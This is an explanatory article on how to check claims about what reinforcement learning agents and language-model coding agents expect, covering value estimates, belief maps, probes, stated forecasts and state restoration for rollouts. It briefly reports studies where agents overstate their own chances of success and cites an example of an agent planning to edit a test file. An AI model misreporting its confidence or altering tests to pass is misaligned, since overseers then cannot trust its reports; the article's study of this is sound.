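# Establishing ground truth for claims about what a reinforcement learning agent expects

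## What it means for an agent to expect something

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment, which may be a board game, a simulated factory or a computer's file system. At each step the agent picks an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives an observation and a number called the reward. Engineers and researchers often describe trained agents as expecting things. They might say that a game-playing program thinks it will win, that a robot foresees a reward in ten steps, or that a coding agent is confident its repair will pass the tests. Some of these claims are false. Establishing ground truth for such a claim means finding evidence that would settle whether it is true, regardless of how the agent appears to an observer.

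### Policy, return and value

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. Today the policy is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. An episode is one run from a starting point to an end, and the return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (Sen, Panda and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example. A robot starts in the first of nine cells in a row, and its goal is the fifth cell. The step that reaches the goal earns a reward of 5, and every other step earns −1. If the policy is "always move right", the episode lasts four steps and the return from the first cell is −1 − 1 − 1 + 5 = 2. The return from the fourth cell is 5, because only the last step remains.

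Many systems give less weight to later rewards, which is called discounting. They multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot's return from the first cell drops from 2 to about 0.94. Murphy, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), interprets this as if the interaction had a probability of $1 - \gamma$ of ending at each step.

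Most environments involve chance, and so do most policies, so the same starting point can lead to different returns. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the average over all of them:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ \pi \,\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over every way the episode could go if the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Suppose the robot's moves sometimes fail. It stays put 30% of the time in the first cell, and it slips back a cell 20% of the time from the second and 10% of the time from the third. Without discounting, the value of the first cell is then about 0.67. Because a value is an average, it need not equal the return of any single episode. In this example every return is a whole number, so no episode returns 0.67.

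The formula describes a fact about a policy and an environment, whether or not anyone knows it. Outside toy problems, nobody can compute the average exactly, so many training algorithms fit a neural network to estimate it from experience. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, introduces value functions as estimates of the expected return. Researchers usually mean this fitted network when they say "value function", and they also call it the critic. It makes sense to check the network's output because it can be wrong.

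### What the agent cannot see

In the row of cells, the robot always knows where it is. But suppose a robot faces a desk with two closed drawers and a key in one of them. The key's location is part of the environment's state, but the robot cannot observe it, so it belongs to the latent state. The robot does have its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Given its history at the start, the key is equally likely to be in either drawer. Then the robot glances into the left drawer with a poor camera that misses a key half the time, and sees no key. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the key is on the left falls from one half to one third. The resulting distribution, one third left and two thirds right, is the belief state.

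The term "belief state" is a little misleading, because it refers to what a perfect reasoner would believe in the robot's position. It follows from the history and the facts about the desk and camera, so a person could work it out with pencil and paper without examining the robot. The robot's own network may contain something close to it or something much cruder. Murphy uses the term both for the Bayesian distribution and, more loosely, for whatever internal memory the agent keeps. Murphy also points out that exact belief states are intractable to compute in general, so there is no reason to assume that a trained agent has one.

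Agents built on language models fit the same scheme. The history is the model's context, which consists of the task, the messages so far and the results of earlier tool calls. An action is a message or a tool call. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats the tools as part of the environment and the scaffold, the surrounding program that manages prompts and memory, as part of the policy. The latent state can be very large. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent working in a company's digital workspace. When the agent updates a customer record, it receives a success message or an error, but the state behind that reply may consist of millions of files, service settings and logs.

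Authors use the word "state" differently, which causes confusion. Some use it for the context alone. For the purpose of restoring such an agent to an earlier point, the state is the context plus the sandbox, the sealed-off computer system in which the agent's commands run. Restoring the context without the sandbox's files would leave the agent with a record of edits that no longer exist.

### Four places to look for an expectation

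Suppose someone claims that the robot at the desk expects to find the key in the right-hand drawer. If the claim is true, the expectation must be somewhere. Depending on the agent's design, it could be in a value estimate, an explicit world model or search tree, the network's internal activations, or a forecast the agent states in words.

A value estimate is compact and easy to read, but it doesn't show which events the agent expects. If finding the key gives a reward of 1 and the critic outputs 0.9, the critic rates the robot's position as promising, but the 0.9 doesn't reveal which drawer the robot is expected to open. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that in general nobody can recover the expected events from the value. It also matters whether the agent uses the estimate to choose its actions. In Q-learning, a classic method, the agent estimates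 the value of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. PPO has long been the standard algorithm for training language models. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that PPO typically trains a separate value network as a baseline for judging the policy's actions. The policy can then act without consulting that network, so it is debatable whose expectation the network's output represents. GRPO, a newer alternative, drops the value network and compares several attempts at the same task with one another, so an agent trained that way may have no critic to read.

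World models and search trees offer much more detail. A world model predicts what the environment will do next, and some agents use one to try out moves before making them. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) calls these agents explicit planners. Its examples include MuZero, which simulates many continuations in a learned model and picks the action that its search visited most often. The most visited continuation is a sequence of predicted states, actions and rewards that a person can inspect directly. This sequence is provisional, because MuZero searches again at every step and the next search may produce a different continuation.

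Other agents have no such component and still behave as if they planned. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets around a small grid and can get them permanently stuck. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the network's activations as input, to predict for each square whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did far better than comparison probes that received only the board, which suggests that the activations carry information about future pushes in a readily usable form. For this agent, a claim like "it plans to push the box left" means that its activations carry such information about that push. The researchers also altered the activations to test whether the decoded plan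 steers the agent.

Language-model agents can also state a forecast. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), an agent writes next to every action its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole episode will succeed. The target is the probability of eventual success given the history so far. *ANTE* (2026) describes a coding agent that makes narrower forecasts. Just before each tool call, it writes a prediction of the outcome, such as whether a test will pass, and a verifier then compares the prediction with the result.

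Stated forecasts are the easiest expectations to collect, but so far they have a poor record. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large models on command-line tasks, every model overestimated its chances before starting. On one benchmark, the gap between predicted and actual success was 13 percentage points for the best-calibrated model and 38 for the worst. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found larger gaps on 100 software repair tasks. When agents based on Gemini 3 Pro reviewed finished repairs, they predicted success 77% of the time on average, against a true rate of 22%. The reviewer was a second agent running on the same underlying model as the agent that wrote the repair, but with different instructions and information. The result is therefore solid evidence of how well such a reviewer forecasts, but at best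 indirect evidence of what the first agent expected while it was working.

The four can differ. For example, a coding agent could write "90% confident" out of habit while its activations carry a fairly good signal that the repair will fail.

### What happens next and what the agent expected

The methods for checking all these claims share a few basic operations. A reset puts the environment, and where needed the agent, back into a chosen earlier state. A rollout is one run of the policy from a given state to the end of the episode or to a cut-off. A simulator is a program that the investigator can reset and run at will in place of the real environment. Counterfactual replay means restoring an earlier state, changing one thing and letting the same agent continue. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) replaces a single action, while *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed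 Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes altering only the history that the agent sees.

Restoring an earlier moment, running the agent forward a thousand times and counting the outcomes measures what happens next, which need not be what the agent expected. If the desk is restored with the key in the left drawer, the robot will find the key on the left in every rollout that succeeds, because that is where the key is. At the restored moment, the robot might have thought the right-hand drawer more likely, or have had no expectation about drawers at all.

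Yau and colleagues show the gap in a real learner. They compared two blackjack agents, one well trained and one trained on a small, fixed stock of past games. For each agent they ran forward simulations. They also kept what they call a belief map, a tally built up during training of the future states that went into the agent's value estimates. In the badly trained agent the map gave extra weight to going bust after drawing another card, and they trace its habit of sticking early to this. Rollouts alone would have hidden the reason, because an agent that stops drawing early seldom goes bust. Yau and colleagues list several sources of such mismatches:

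- chance in the environment
- differences between the training and test environments
- systematic biases in the learning method
- the reuse of stored experience

We should therefore separate two kinds of claim. An accuracy claim is that the agent's prediction matches what happens. An attribution claim is that the agent has a certain expectation, correct or not. Either can be true without the other. If the robot at the desk expects the key to be in the right-hand drawer but it is in the left, the attribution claim is true and the prediction is wrong. The experiments of Chung and colleagues include the reverse case, in which fairly accurate predictions about the agent came from an outside predictor and not from the agent itself. They trained the predictor on the Sokoban board and MuZero's current move, without access to MuZero's search, and it got all of the next five moves right about 40%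 of the time.

Accuracy claims need to be checked against outcomes, usually many of them, and rollouts are a good way to get them. Attribution claims need evidence about the agent itself, for instance that the supposed expectation can be read from its internals and that changing it changes how the agent acts. More rollouts will not establish an attribution claim, and neither will training the agent to forecast better. Hathidara's method rewards stated confidence for matching the eventual outcome, which the paper explicitly distinguishes from estimating the agent's internal belief. A model could learn to write well-calibrated numbers that play no part in how it chooses its actions.

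## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

To check the claim "the agent expects to succeed", we must first specify what counts as success, by when, and under what conditions. These details define the quantity we measure to test an accuracy claim, or look for in the agent to test an attribution claim.

Reinforcement learning already has a way to specify such quantities. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) treats a value function as a question about future reward and the agent's estimate as an answer. The true value function is then the ground truth for the estimate. Each question has four parts: a policy, a reward for each step, a rule for when to stop counting, and a final reward at that point. None of these has to come from the agent's own task. For example, in a game that gives a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an investigator can ask how many more moves the game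 will last by setting the step reward to 1 and the final reward to 0. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) separates these question parameters from answer parameters, which determine how the agent learns its prediction. A claim about what the agent expects has to specify the question parameters, however the agent learned its answer.

### From "expects to succeed" to a number

A checkable claim should first specify the agent's policy. For a language-model agent, this includes the sampler, which is the rule that picks the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's probabilities, and the temperature, a setting that shifts probability towards unlikely tokens when it is above 1. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran one model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a coding agent on the same 50 software issues. With a common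 sampler called top-p, the agent resolved 46% of the issues at temperature 1 and none at temperature 1.5. With another sampler, top-nσ, it resolved 52% at both temperatures. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 90%. In their text-generation tests, the median number of tokens it kept rose from 2 at temperature 1 to about 90,000 at temperature 2. So the claim "this agent will fix about half of these issues" can be right or completely wrong depending on the sampler and temperature, which aren't part of the network.

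Switching the randomness off can also change the agent's behavior. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a model that searches a code repository for the files that matter to a task. With greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, it found the right files at a rate of 0.11 on 450 tasks. With a single sampled attempt at temperature 0.9, the rate was 0.31. The model submitted a result only 21% of the time with greedy decoding, compared with 72% with sampling.

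Exploration, meaning the random moves that many agents make while they learn, has a similar effect. The robot in the row of cells earns 2 from the first cell if it always moves right and no move fails. If one move in ten goes left instead, and a left move in the first cell leaves the robot where it is, the average return falls to about 1.16. Q-learning estimates the value of always taking the best-looking action, even while the agent explores. Scoring its estimates against returns from exploring episodes will therefore show errors caused by the comparison itself.

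The claim must also say what information the prediction is based on. If the key is in the left drawer, the probability that it is there is one third given the robot's history and 100% given the full state. It also matters whether the information includes the next action. A Q-value is a value that takes both the situation and the next action as given. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) proves that, given the history and the next action, the forecast of an episode's total reward with the lowest mean squared error is the reward so far plus the Q-value. If the only reward is 1 for success and there is no discounting, the Q-value before the end is the probability of success. Under those conditions, "70% confident" and "a value of 0.7" are the same prediction, but adding a small penalty for every step makes them different.

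The choice of reward causes confusion in robotics, where "the arm expects to be nearly done" could refer to several estimates. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) distinguishes progress within the current stage, time left and expected return. The progress estimate goes wrong if the model misclassifies the arm's current stage, the estimate of time left goes wrong if the arm's speed changes, and the expected return goes wrong if the policy changes.

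A constant discount factor $\gamma$ sets an effective horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. *General Value Function Networks* (2018) gives the examples of 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. These horizons are soft. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 15 steps away still has some weight, so a claim about what happens "within ten steps" needs a hard cut-off instead.

The table below shows how much these details matter, using the robot whose moves sometimes fail. The robot, the floor and the policy ("always try to move right") stay the same, and only the question changes.

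| Question about the robot in the first cell | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Mean return, no discounting | 0.67 |
| Mean return, discount factor 0.9 | −0.32 |
| Most likely return, no discounting | 2 |
| Probability of a positive return, no discounting | 66% |
| Probability of reaching the goal within four steps | 50% |
| Probability of reaching the goal within six steps | 81% |
| Probability of ever reaching the goal | 100% |

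A robot with perfect estimates would "expect to come out ahead" without discounting and "expect a loss" with it.

Mean success rates can also hide differences in the probability of an event, such as succeeding at least once in several attempts. *Devstral* (2025) reports tests of a coding model at four temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. The model succeeded in about 43% of single attempts at every temperature, but allowing several attempts helped much more at some temperatures than at others. To see how this can happen, suppose one agent always solves the first of two tasks and never the second, while another solves each task half the time. Both average 50%. With two independent attempts per task, the first agent still averages 50%, but the second averages 75%.

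Even one step can involve several events. In an example from *ANTE*, the coding agent is about to run a script that reproduces a bug. It predicts that the target test will fail, because the bug is still there, and that the command will run properly. One can correctly say that the agent expects failure and that it expects success, as long as one specifies the event in each case.

Claims about sequences need particular care. "The agent expects to go left, pick up the key and open the door" might mean that this is the most likely sequence, or that it is likely to happen. If a task has 20 steps and each goes as planned 90% of the time, the whole plan works out only 12% of the time, though it may still be by far the most likely sequence.

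A checkable claim therefore specifies:

- the policy that continues, including sampler settings, exploration and any limit on steps
- the information the prediction is based on, and whether that includes the next action
- the reward or event that counts
- the discount factor and the horizon
- whether the prediction is a mean, a probability, a yes-or-no event or a sequence

For a coding agent, "it expects to succeed" might become: "Given its context after step 40, and running with top-p sampling at temperature 1 for at most 500 steps, the agent has at least a 70% chance of producing a patch that passes the repository's tests." Rollouts can test whether the agent has that chance of success. The attribution claim is that the agent has an estimate of at least 70% for this event, and it must also specify a location for the estimate, such as a stated forecast or the activations. A critic trained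 on discounted return with a penalty per step estimates a different quantity, so its output could not directly show whether the attribution claim is true.

### Why a value does not reveal expected events

The checklist doesn't help if the claim is about events and the agent provides only a value. Yau and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the expected events from the value, using an example with two decisions in sequence. From the start, the agent moves to an upper or a lower node and gets no reward. At the upper node, "up" ends the episode with a reward of 2 and "down" ends it with 1. At the lower node, "up" ends it with 1 and "down" with 2. Going up twice and going down twice both return 2, the highest possible return. An agent that has settled on either route gives the start a value of 2, so the value doesn't show which route it expects to take.

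The formal theorem covers only problems with more than one optimal policy, but the ambiguity also arises in problems with just one. A value is an average of summed rewards, so many combinations of rewards and probabilities produce the same number. A value of 1 could mean a guaranteed reward of 1, or a 50% chance of a reward of 2 and otherwise nothing.

Yau and colleagues' conclusion is too strong in another respect. They write that no post-hoc method, meaning one applied after training, could recover what the agent expects, but their proof assumes that the investigator sees only the value. Suppose the investigator also knows the chain and watches the agent go up at the start. The agent's values at the upper node are 2 for "up" and 1 for "down", so it will evidently go up again. A network's activations can also carry information missing from its output, as the Sokoban probes suggest. The theorem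 rules out reading expected events from the values, but it does not by itself rule out evidence from the network's internals or the agent's behaviour.

### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues propose recording the missing information during training. For each situation $s$ and action $a$, their belief map $H(s,a)$ is a table with one cell for every pair of state and action that could follow. Each cell holds the expected number of future visits to that pair, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning updates a value, the map gets a matching update:

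$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma H(s_{t+1},a^*) - H(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is a table with a 1 in the cell for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. Replacing $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ with the reward and $H$ with $Q$ gives the ordinary Q-learning update.

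Because the two updates match, the map and the values should agree. Multiplying each expected visit by the reward for that pair and adding up the results should give back the Q-value:

$$\sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\, R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

The consistency condition requires the Q-value to equal the sum of the map's entries, each multiplied by its reward. In the decision chain with a learning rate of 0.1, the agent receives 2 the first time it goes up from the upper node, and the Q-value rises from 0 to 0.2. The map's entry for that state and action rises from 0 to 0.1, and 0.1 × 2 is 0.2. Yau and colleagues prove by induction that the condition holds after every update, provided that the method uses tables, both tables start at zero, and the reward depends only on the state and action. After training, going up and going down at the start have equal Q-values, but their maps show different routes.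 The map for going up has a 1 for going up again, and the map for going down has a 1 for going down again.

Consistency alone is weak evidence, because many maps fit the same values. The map is informative because it is learned from the same experience, in the same order, as the values. It shows which future states went into the value, but the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. It therefore won't satisfy someone who says an agent "has" an expectation only if the agent can use it. The case is weaker still for deep networks. They start from random weights, so the guarantee fails, and a second network has to learn the map and can introduce errors. Yau and colleagues warn that, with deep Q-learning, the method could attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

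The badly trained blackjack agent, whose belief map gives extra weight to going bust, is the clearest example of rollouts being the wrong check on an attribution claim. The agent learned from a small replay buffer, a store of past games that the learning algorithm reuses. In the hand that Yau and colleagues show, the player has 7, the dealer shows 5, and the player draws. No single card can take a player from 7 past 21, so any risk of going bust comes from drawing again later. Forward simulation uses fresh cards and the agent's cautious policy, so it doesn't reproduce the outcomes that made drawing look bad during training. An investigator who used the simulation to decide whether the agent "expects to go bust if it keeps drawing" would be measuring the wrong thing. The heat maps cover a single hand, so they show that the gap exists but give little indication of how common or large such gaps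 are.

A mismatch can occur even when the agent has learned nothing false. Yau and colleagues also trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart. The system is deterministic, so every simulation from the same start follows the same path. But the agent saw positions and speeds only as one of 162 combinations of coarse bins, and its belief map spread over many possible futures. They attribute the difference to these coarse bins. The simulation started from the exact state, while the map reflected only what the agent could see.

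### One late reward or four early ones

Instead of recording future states, one can split the value by time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the idea with a drone that can go up or down. Going up leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, and going down leads to four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The numbers look alike, but the expected rewards behind them are very different:

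| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The chest is four steps away, so it counts for 4 × 0.95⁴, or about 3.26. The drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner. Without discounting, both routes would be worth 4, and the drone would face the same ambiguity as the agent in the decision chain.

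Temporal reward decomposition makes the agent's network produce the rows of this table. For each action, the network outputs the expected discounted reward at each of the next $N$ steps, plus one number for all later rewards, instead of a single Q-value. These outputs add up to the usual Q-value, so the agent can choose actions as before. In training, the first output learns to match the reward the agent receives. A reward three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move, so the output for three steps learns to match the next state's output for two steps, multiplied by the discount factor. Towers and colleagues also tried training only the sum, but the network failed to learn the correct split, which makes sense because many splits have the same sum.

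Towers and colleagues applied the method to Atari games with $N = 40$. Their agents learn from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so the outputs do not predict the score on the screen. Where a clipped reward can only be 0 or 1, though, its expected value is also the probability of getting it. In one Space Invaders position, the network predicted rewards about 6 and 15 steps ahead with high confidence. Its predictions of later rewards were spread over several steps, which suggests that the agent was less certain of their timing. Towers and colleagues support these readings by pointing out that the player can only shoot at intervals, which fits the predicted timing. A stricter test would compare each predicted probability with how often the reward arrives.

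### Whether it is still the same agent

Both methods need training, which matters if the claim is about an agent that already exists. In the tabular case, a belief map leaves the learning of the values unchanged, so adding one to a new agent requires only extra memory and computing time. A map can't be added to a finished agent unless someone kept a complete log of the training experience in its original order, which an investigator could use to repeat the updates and rebuild the map. Training a new agent in the same way is a poor substitute because, according to Yau and colleagues, their explanations apply to one particular agent and may not carry over even to others with similar training.

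Towers and colleagues start from finished Atari agents and train new networks to imitate them. Each new network first learns from a million stored steps of the original agent's play, then plays another four million steps itself. In one set of runs, the new agents' scores were close to the originals' but higher in all three games: 399 against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. The two evidently did not play in exactly the same way. Their Q-values were also close, but two agents can agree on every Q-value and still differ about when the rewards will come, because a value does not determine the rewards behind it. The decomposition is good evidence about the new agent, but before applying it to the original, one would want to know at least how often the two choose the same action, especially in the situations the claim is about.

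Later work avoids retraining the agent but requires training extra predictors. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) develop the idea of training extra value functions, which they trace to Yau and colleagues among others. They leave the finished policy unchanged and train a separate predictor for each kind of event to estimate its probability at each future step. Their example is a simulated taxi that uses one unit of fuel per move and gets stuck in traffic 10% of the time. A value would show only that 10 units of fuel are better than 9. The predictors show that with 10 units, the taxi will probably pick up its passenger in steps 4–5 and drop them off in steps 9–10. With 9 units it will probably refuel first, and the pickup comes no earlier than step 18.

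The simulation is small enough for Ruggeri and colleagues to compute the exact probabilities and compare the predictions with them. For the actions that the policy chose, the mean squared error was below 0.001 for every kind of event, although the largest single errors were between 0.12 and 0.28. This is a good way to make precise claims about how accurately events are predicted, but it does not establish what the taxi agent expects, because the predictors learn from what happens in the environment and use no information from inside the agent. If the taxi agent had learned from a skewed buffer, as the blackjack agent did, accurate predictors would still give the true probabilities.

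In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières places belief maps and temporal reward decomposition under "expected outcomes", a class of 31 works that explain an action by what should follow from it. Most describe future states or rewards. The label covers numbers from very different sources, including tallies kept during training, outputs of the agent's own network and predictions by outside models. There is also little evidence on which methods work best, since only 55 of the survey's 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning compare their explanations with those of another method.

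## Restoring the environment and the agent to an earlier moment

To test whether a coding agent has a 70% chance of success given its context after step 40, an investigator has to return to step 40, usually many times. The reset must restore everything in the environment and the agent that can affect what happens next. If it misses something, the agent continues from a situation that never occurred, and its results reflect the chance of success from that situation instead of the original one.

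A reset can fail without producing an error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into this with AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps in which agents write code to do things such as send messages and make payments. They copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the databases it already held in memory, so the copying had no effect. They noticed only because they also compared the restored data with the original.

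### Two simple cases: a game emulator and a physics engine

An Atari emulator is about as simple as environments get, because the whole game fits into a small block of memory, but a copy of it can still be incomplete. The standard copying function in Shimmy, a package that connects the emulator to reinforcement learning code, omits the random-number generator unless the user asks for it. Shimmy's *Atari Environments* warns that restoring such a copy "will not give an identical environment".

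A random-number generator produces a long sequence fixed by a starting number, the seed. Each draw advances the generator one place in that sequence, so reproducing later chance events requires both the seed and the current position. By default, the emulator ignores the agent's action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one, and the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* encourage researchers to keep the default level of randomness. Two copies that draw independently agree on whether to repeat in 62.5% of draws, and they agree on ten draws in a row less than 1% of the time. Shimmy also uses a second generator for games that skip a random number of frames, so restoring only one generator may not be enough.

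The investigator also has to restore the agent's own state. Many Atari agents receive the last four screens as input. If the investigator restores the emulator but not these screens, the agent's input mixes screens from two different moments for the next few steps. Some agents use recurrent networks, which carry memory in their activations from one step to the next, and the reset has to restore that memory too.

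Positions and velocities aren't enough to restore a simulation exactly in MuJoCo, a physics engine for simulating robots and other moving bodies, even though the engine is deterministic. MuJoCo's *Simulation* also lists, among other things, the activation of simulated muscles, the time, any forces the user applies, and the accelerations from the previous step, which the engine uses as a first guess, called a warm start, when it solves for contact forces. A different first guess has a negligible effect on the physics of one step, but in many physical systems small differences grow exponentially, and the restored simulation soon follows a different path from the original. MuJoCo can also save time by putting resting objects to "sleep", and loading a saved state wakes them up, even if the state includes everything on the list. Only a copy of the engine's entire data structure restores them as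 they were.

Another engine, Genesis World, offers a light snapshot and a complete one. According to its *Checkpoints and simulation state*, the light snapshot holds positions, velocities and similar quantities. Restoring it sets the simulated clock to zero, regardless of when the snapshot was taken, so a controller that depends on the time would behave differently. The complete snapshot adds the clock, the contacts and the solver's stored guesses, and after a restore the simulation continues bit for bit as it did originally.

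Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* guarantees identical results for rigid bodies on the same hardware and software version. Results can vary across hardware, and there is no guarantee for cloth or soft bodies.

The tutorial *Restoring the MuJoCo State*, by ubi-coro, suggests reading the restored state back and comparing it with the saved copy. This simple check catches a failed write, but it can't detect a quantity that was left out of the saved copy.

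### What an agent on a computer depends on

For a language-model agent with a sandbox, the list is longer:

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Files and databases | The agent remembers edits that no longer exist |
| Running processes, including the open shell | A server is down, or a command runs in the wrong folder |
| Clock | Login tokens expire early, or time limits start again |
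| Credentials and login sessions | The agent is logged out, or a cancelled login works again |
| Position of each random-number stream | Different tool calls fail by chance |
| The agent's context and any separate memory | The agent acts on different information |
| Model version, prompts and sampler settings | A different policy continues the run |

Most tools save only some of this. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, is typical. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* explains that Inspect saves the agent's messages, selected folders and the record of events, but loses running processes and open network connections. This is reasonable for its purpose of resuming long evaluations after a crash, but the agent must cope with whatever is missing. Saving a container, a common type of sandbox, as a new image has similar gaps. According to DAPLab, a research group at Columbia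 University, this keeps edited files and installed packages but drops background jobs and the shell's context, such as its current folder and variables.

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these gaps matter. They took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had solved, caused one crash at a random point in each, and tried to resume. When they replayed the agent's recorded actions after the crash, 6% of tasks succeeded with only the conversation restored, and 48% with both the conversation and files restored. When they let the live model continue instead, the rates were 28% and 34%.

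A live agent can sometimes notice that something is missing and repair it, which probably explains why it did better than the recorded actions when only the conversation survived. Such repairs are useful after a crash, but they bias a measurement of the agent's chances from step 40, because the agent is dealing with damage that the original run never had. Wu and colleagues' system, Crab, also saves running processes when they matter, and it recovered correctly in every task.

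### Loading a snapshot or repeating the actions

The investigator can return to step 40 either by loading a snapshot from that moment or by starting a fresh environment and repeating the 40 recorded actions without querying the model.

Re-executing the logged actions works even without a snapshot, provided the log is complete. It also rebuilds running processes and shell settings. With a fixed seed, it can bring the random-number streams to the right position, because the repeated actions use the same draws. But every command has to behave as it did the first time. A package download may fetch a newer version, and a command that reads the clock will return a different time. An email the agent sent at step 12 will go out again unless the investigator blocks it. Long runs also take a long time to repeat.

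Repeating the same actions doesn't guarantee reaching the same state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss a study in which Min and colleagues restored AppWorld at 590 points by re-executing recorded code. Min and colleagues checked each restoration with a hash, a short value computed from data, but they computed it from the task, the step number and the code, not from the resulting state. Two restorations could therefore have the same hash and different databases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no mismatches in their own small tests on AppWorld, so the 590 restorations may well have been correct, though nobody measured this.

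Loading a snapshot avoids repeating old actions, and the time it takes need not grow with the length of the run. But a snapshot holds only what someone chose to include, a weakness that the Atari emulator illustrates.

### Exact replay and equal distributions

A restored run can match the original exactly or only in distribution. An exact replay repeats every step of the original, including chance events. If the run matches only in distribution, individual runs may differ, but every outcome is as likely as it was at the original moment. Suppose the robot in the row of cells tried to leave the second cell and slipped back, which happens 20% of the time. It would slip every time in an exact replay, but in about 20% of attempts if the reset matches only in distribution.

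Different claims need different kinds of match:

| Claim | What the reset must provide |
|---|---|
| "This run would have succeeded if the tool call at step 41 had worked" | Exact replay of everything except that call and its effects |
| "From step 40, the agent has a 70% chance of success" | Equal distributions, with new random numbers for each run |
| "At step 40, the agent's activations showed a plan to edit the test file" | The agent's exact input and memory at step 40 |

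Exact replay would be a problem for the 70% claim. If the reset restores every random stream, including the one used to sample the model's words, a thousand rollouts will all be identical. The investigator should restore everything except the random streams and give each rollout a new seed. The claim about activations is an attribution claim. The investigator can check it without running the environment, as long as they can feed the same network the same input and memory.

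The two kinds of match also require different evidence. One live continuation is enough to test exact replay from a given state, because the restored run either matches it or doesn't. Comparing probabilities takes many runs, but any given moment has only one live continuation, so investigators can use many states and compare one live and one restored continuation of each. They should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. With 100 independent runs on each side and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 runs on each side, it is about 4.

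Pakhomov and Nijkamp use the term "replay certificate" for the measured agreement between restored runs and the original. They argue that any explanation based on replays should come with one, but none of the earlier replay methods they reviewed provided one.

### Identical snapshots that continued differently

Their experiment shows why a certificate is necessary. They used AgentCE-Bench, a test environment in which an agent fills hidden slots in a grid by calling tools, and added their own snapshot software. The experiment used no language model. A fixed script containing the right answers continued each run and retried any failed tool call.

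With tool failures switched off, the snapshots appeared to work perfectly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies of each of 108 states, and the hashes always matched. The hashes also detected all 45 changes that the researchers deliberately made to single fields.

Then they made tool calls fail at random, at a rate of 0.05 or 0.20. They tested 24 states, which covered six subject areas, two numbers of hidden slots, and points one third and two thirds of the way through the run. Each tool call drew from a random-number stream, and the snapshot did not record the stream's position. In the main version, each state had its own seed. They let the live run continue, restored the snapshot into a new process with the same seed, and compared the two.

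| Comparison | States that differed at failure rate 0.05 | States that differed at failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and re-executed actions | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and restored snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and restored snapshot with stream position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

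The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states but differed from the live run in 9 and 20 of them. Setting the seed put each new process at a fixed starting point in the random-number stream, but the live run had already moved further along. All five copies therefore started from the same wrong position and met the same tool failures, which were often different from those in the live run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position in the stream, every difference disappeared.

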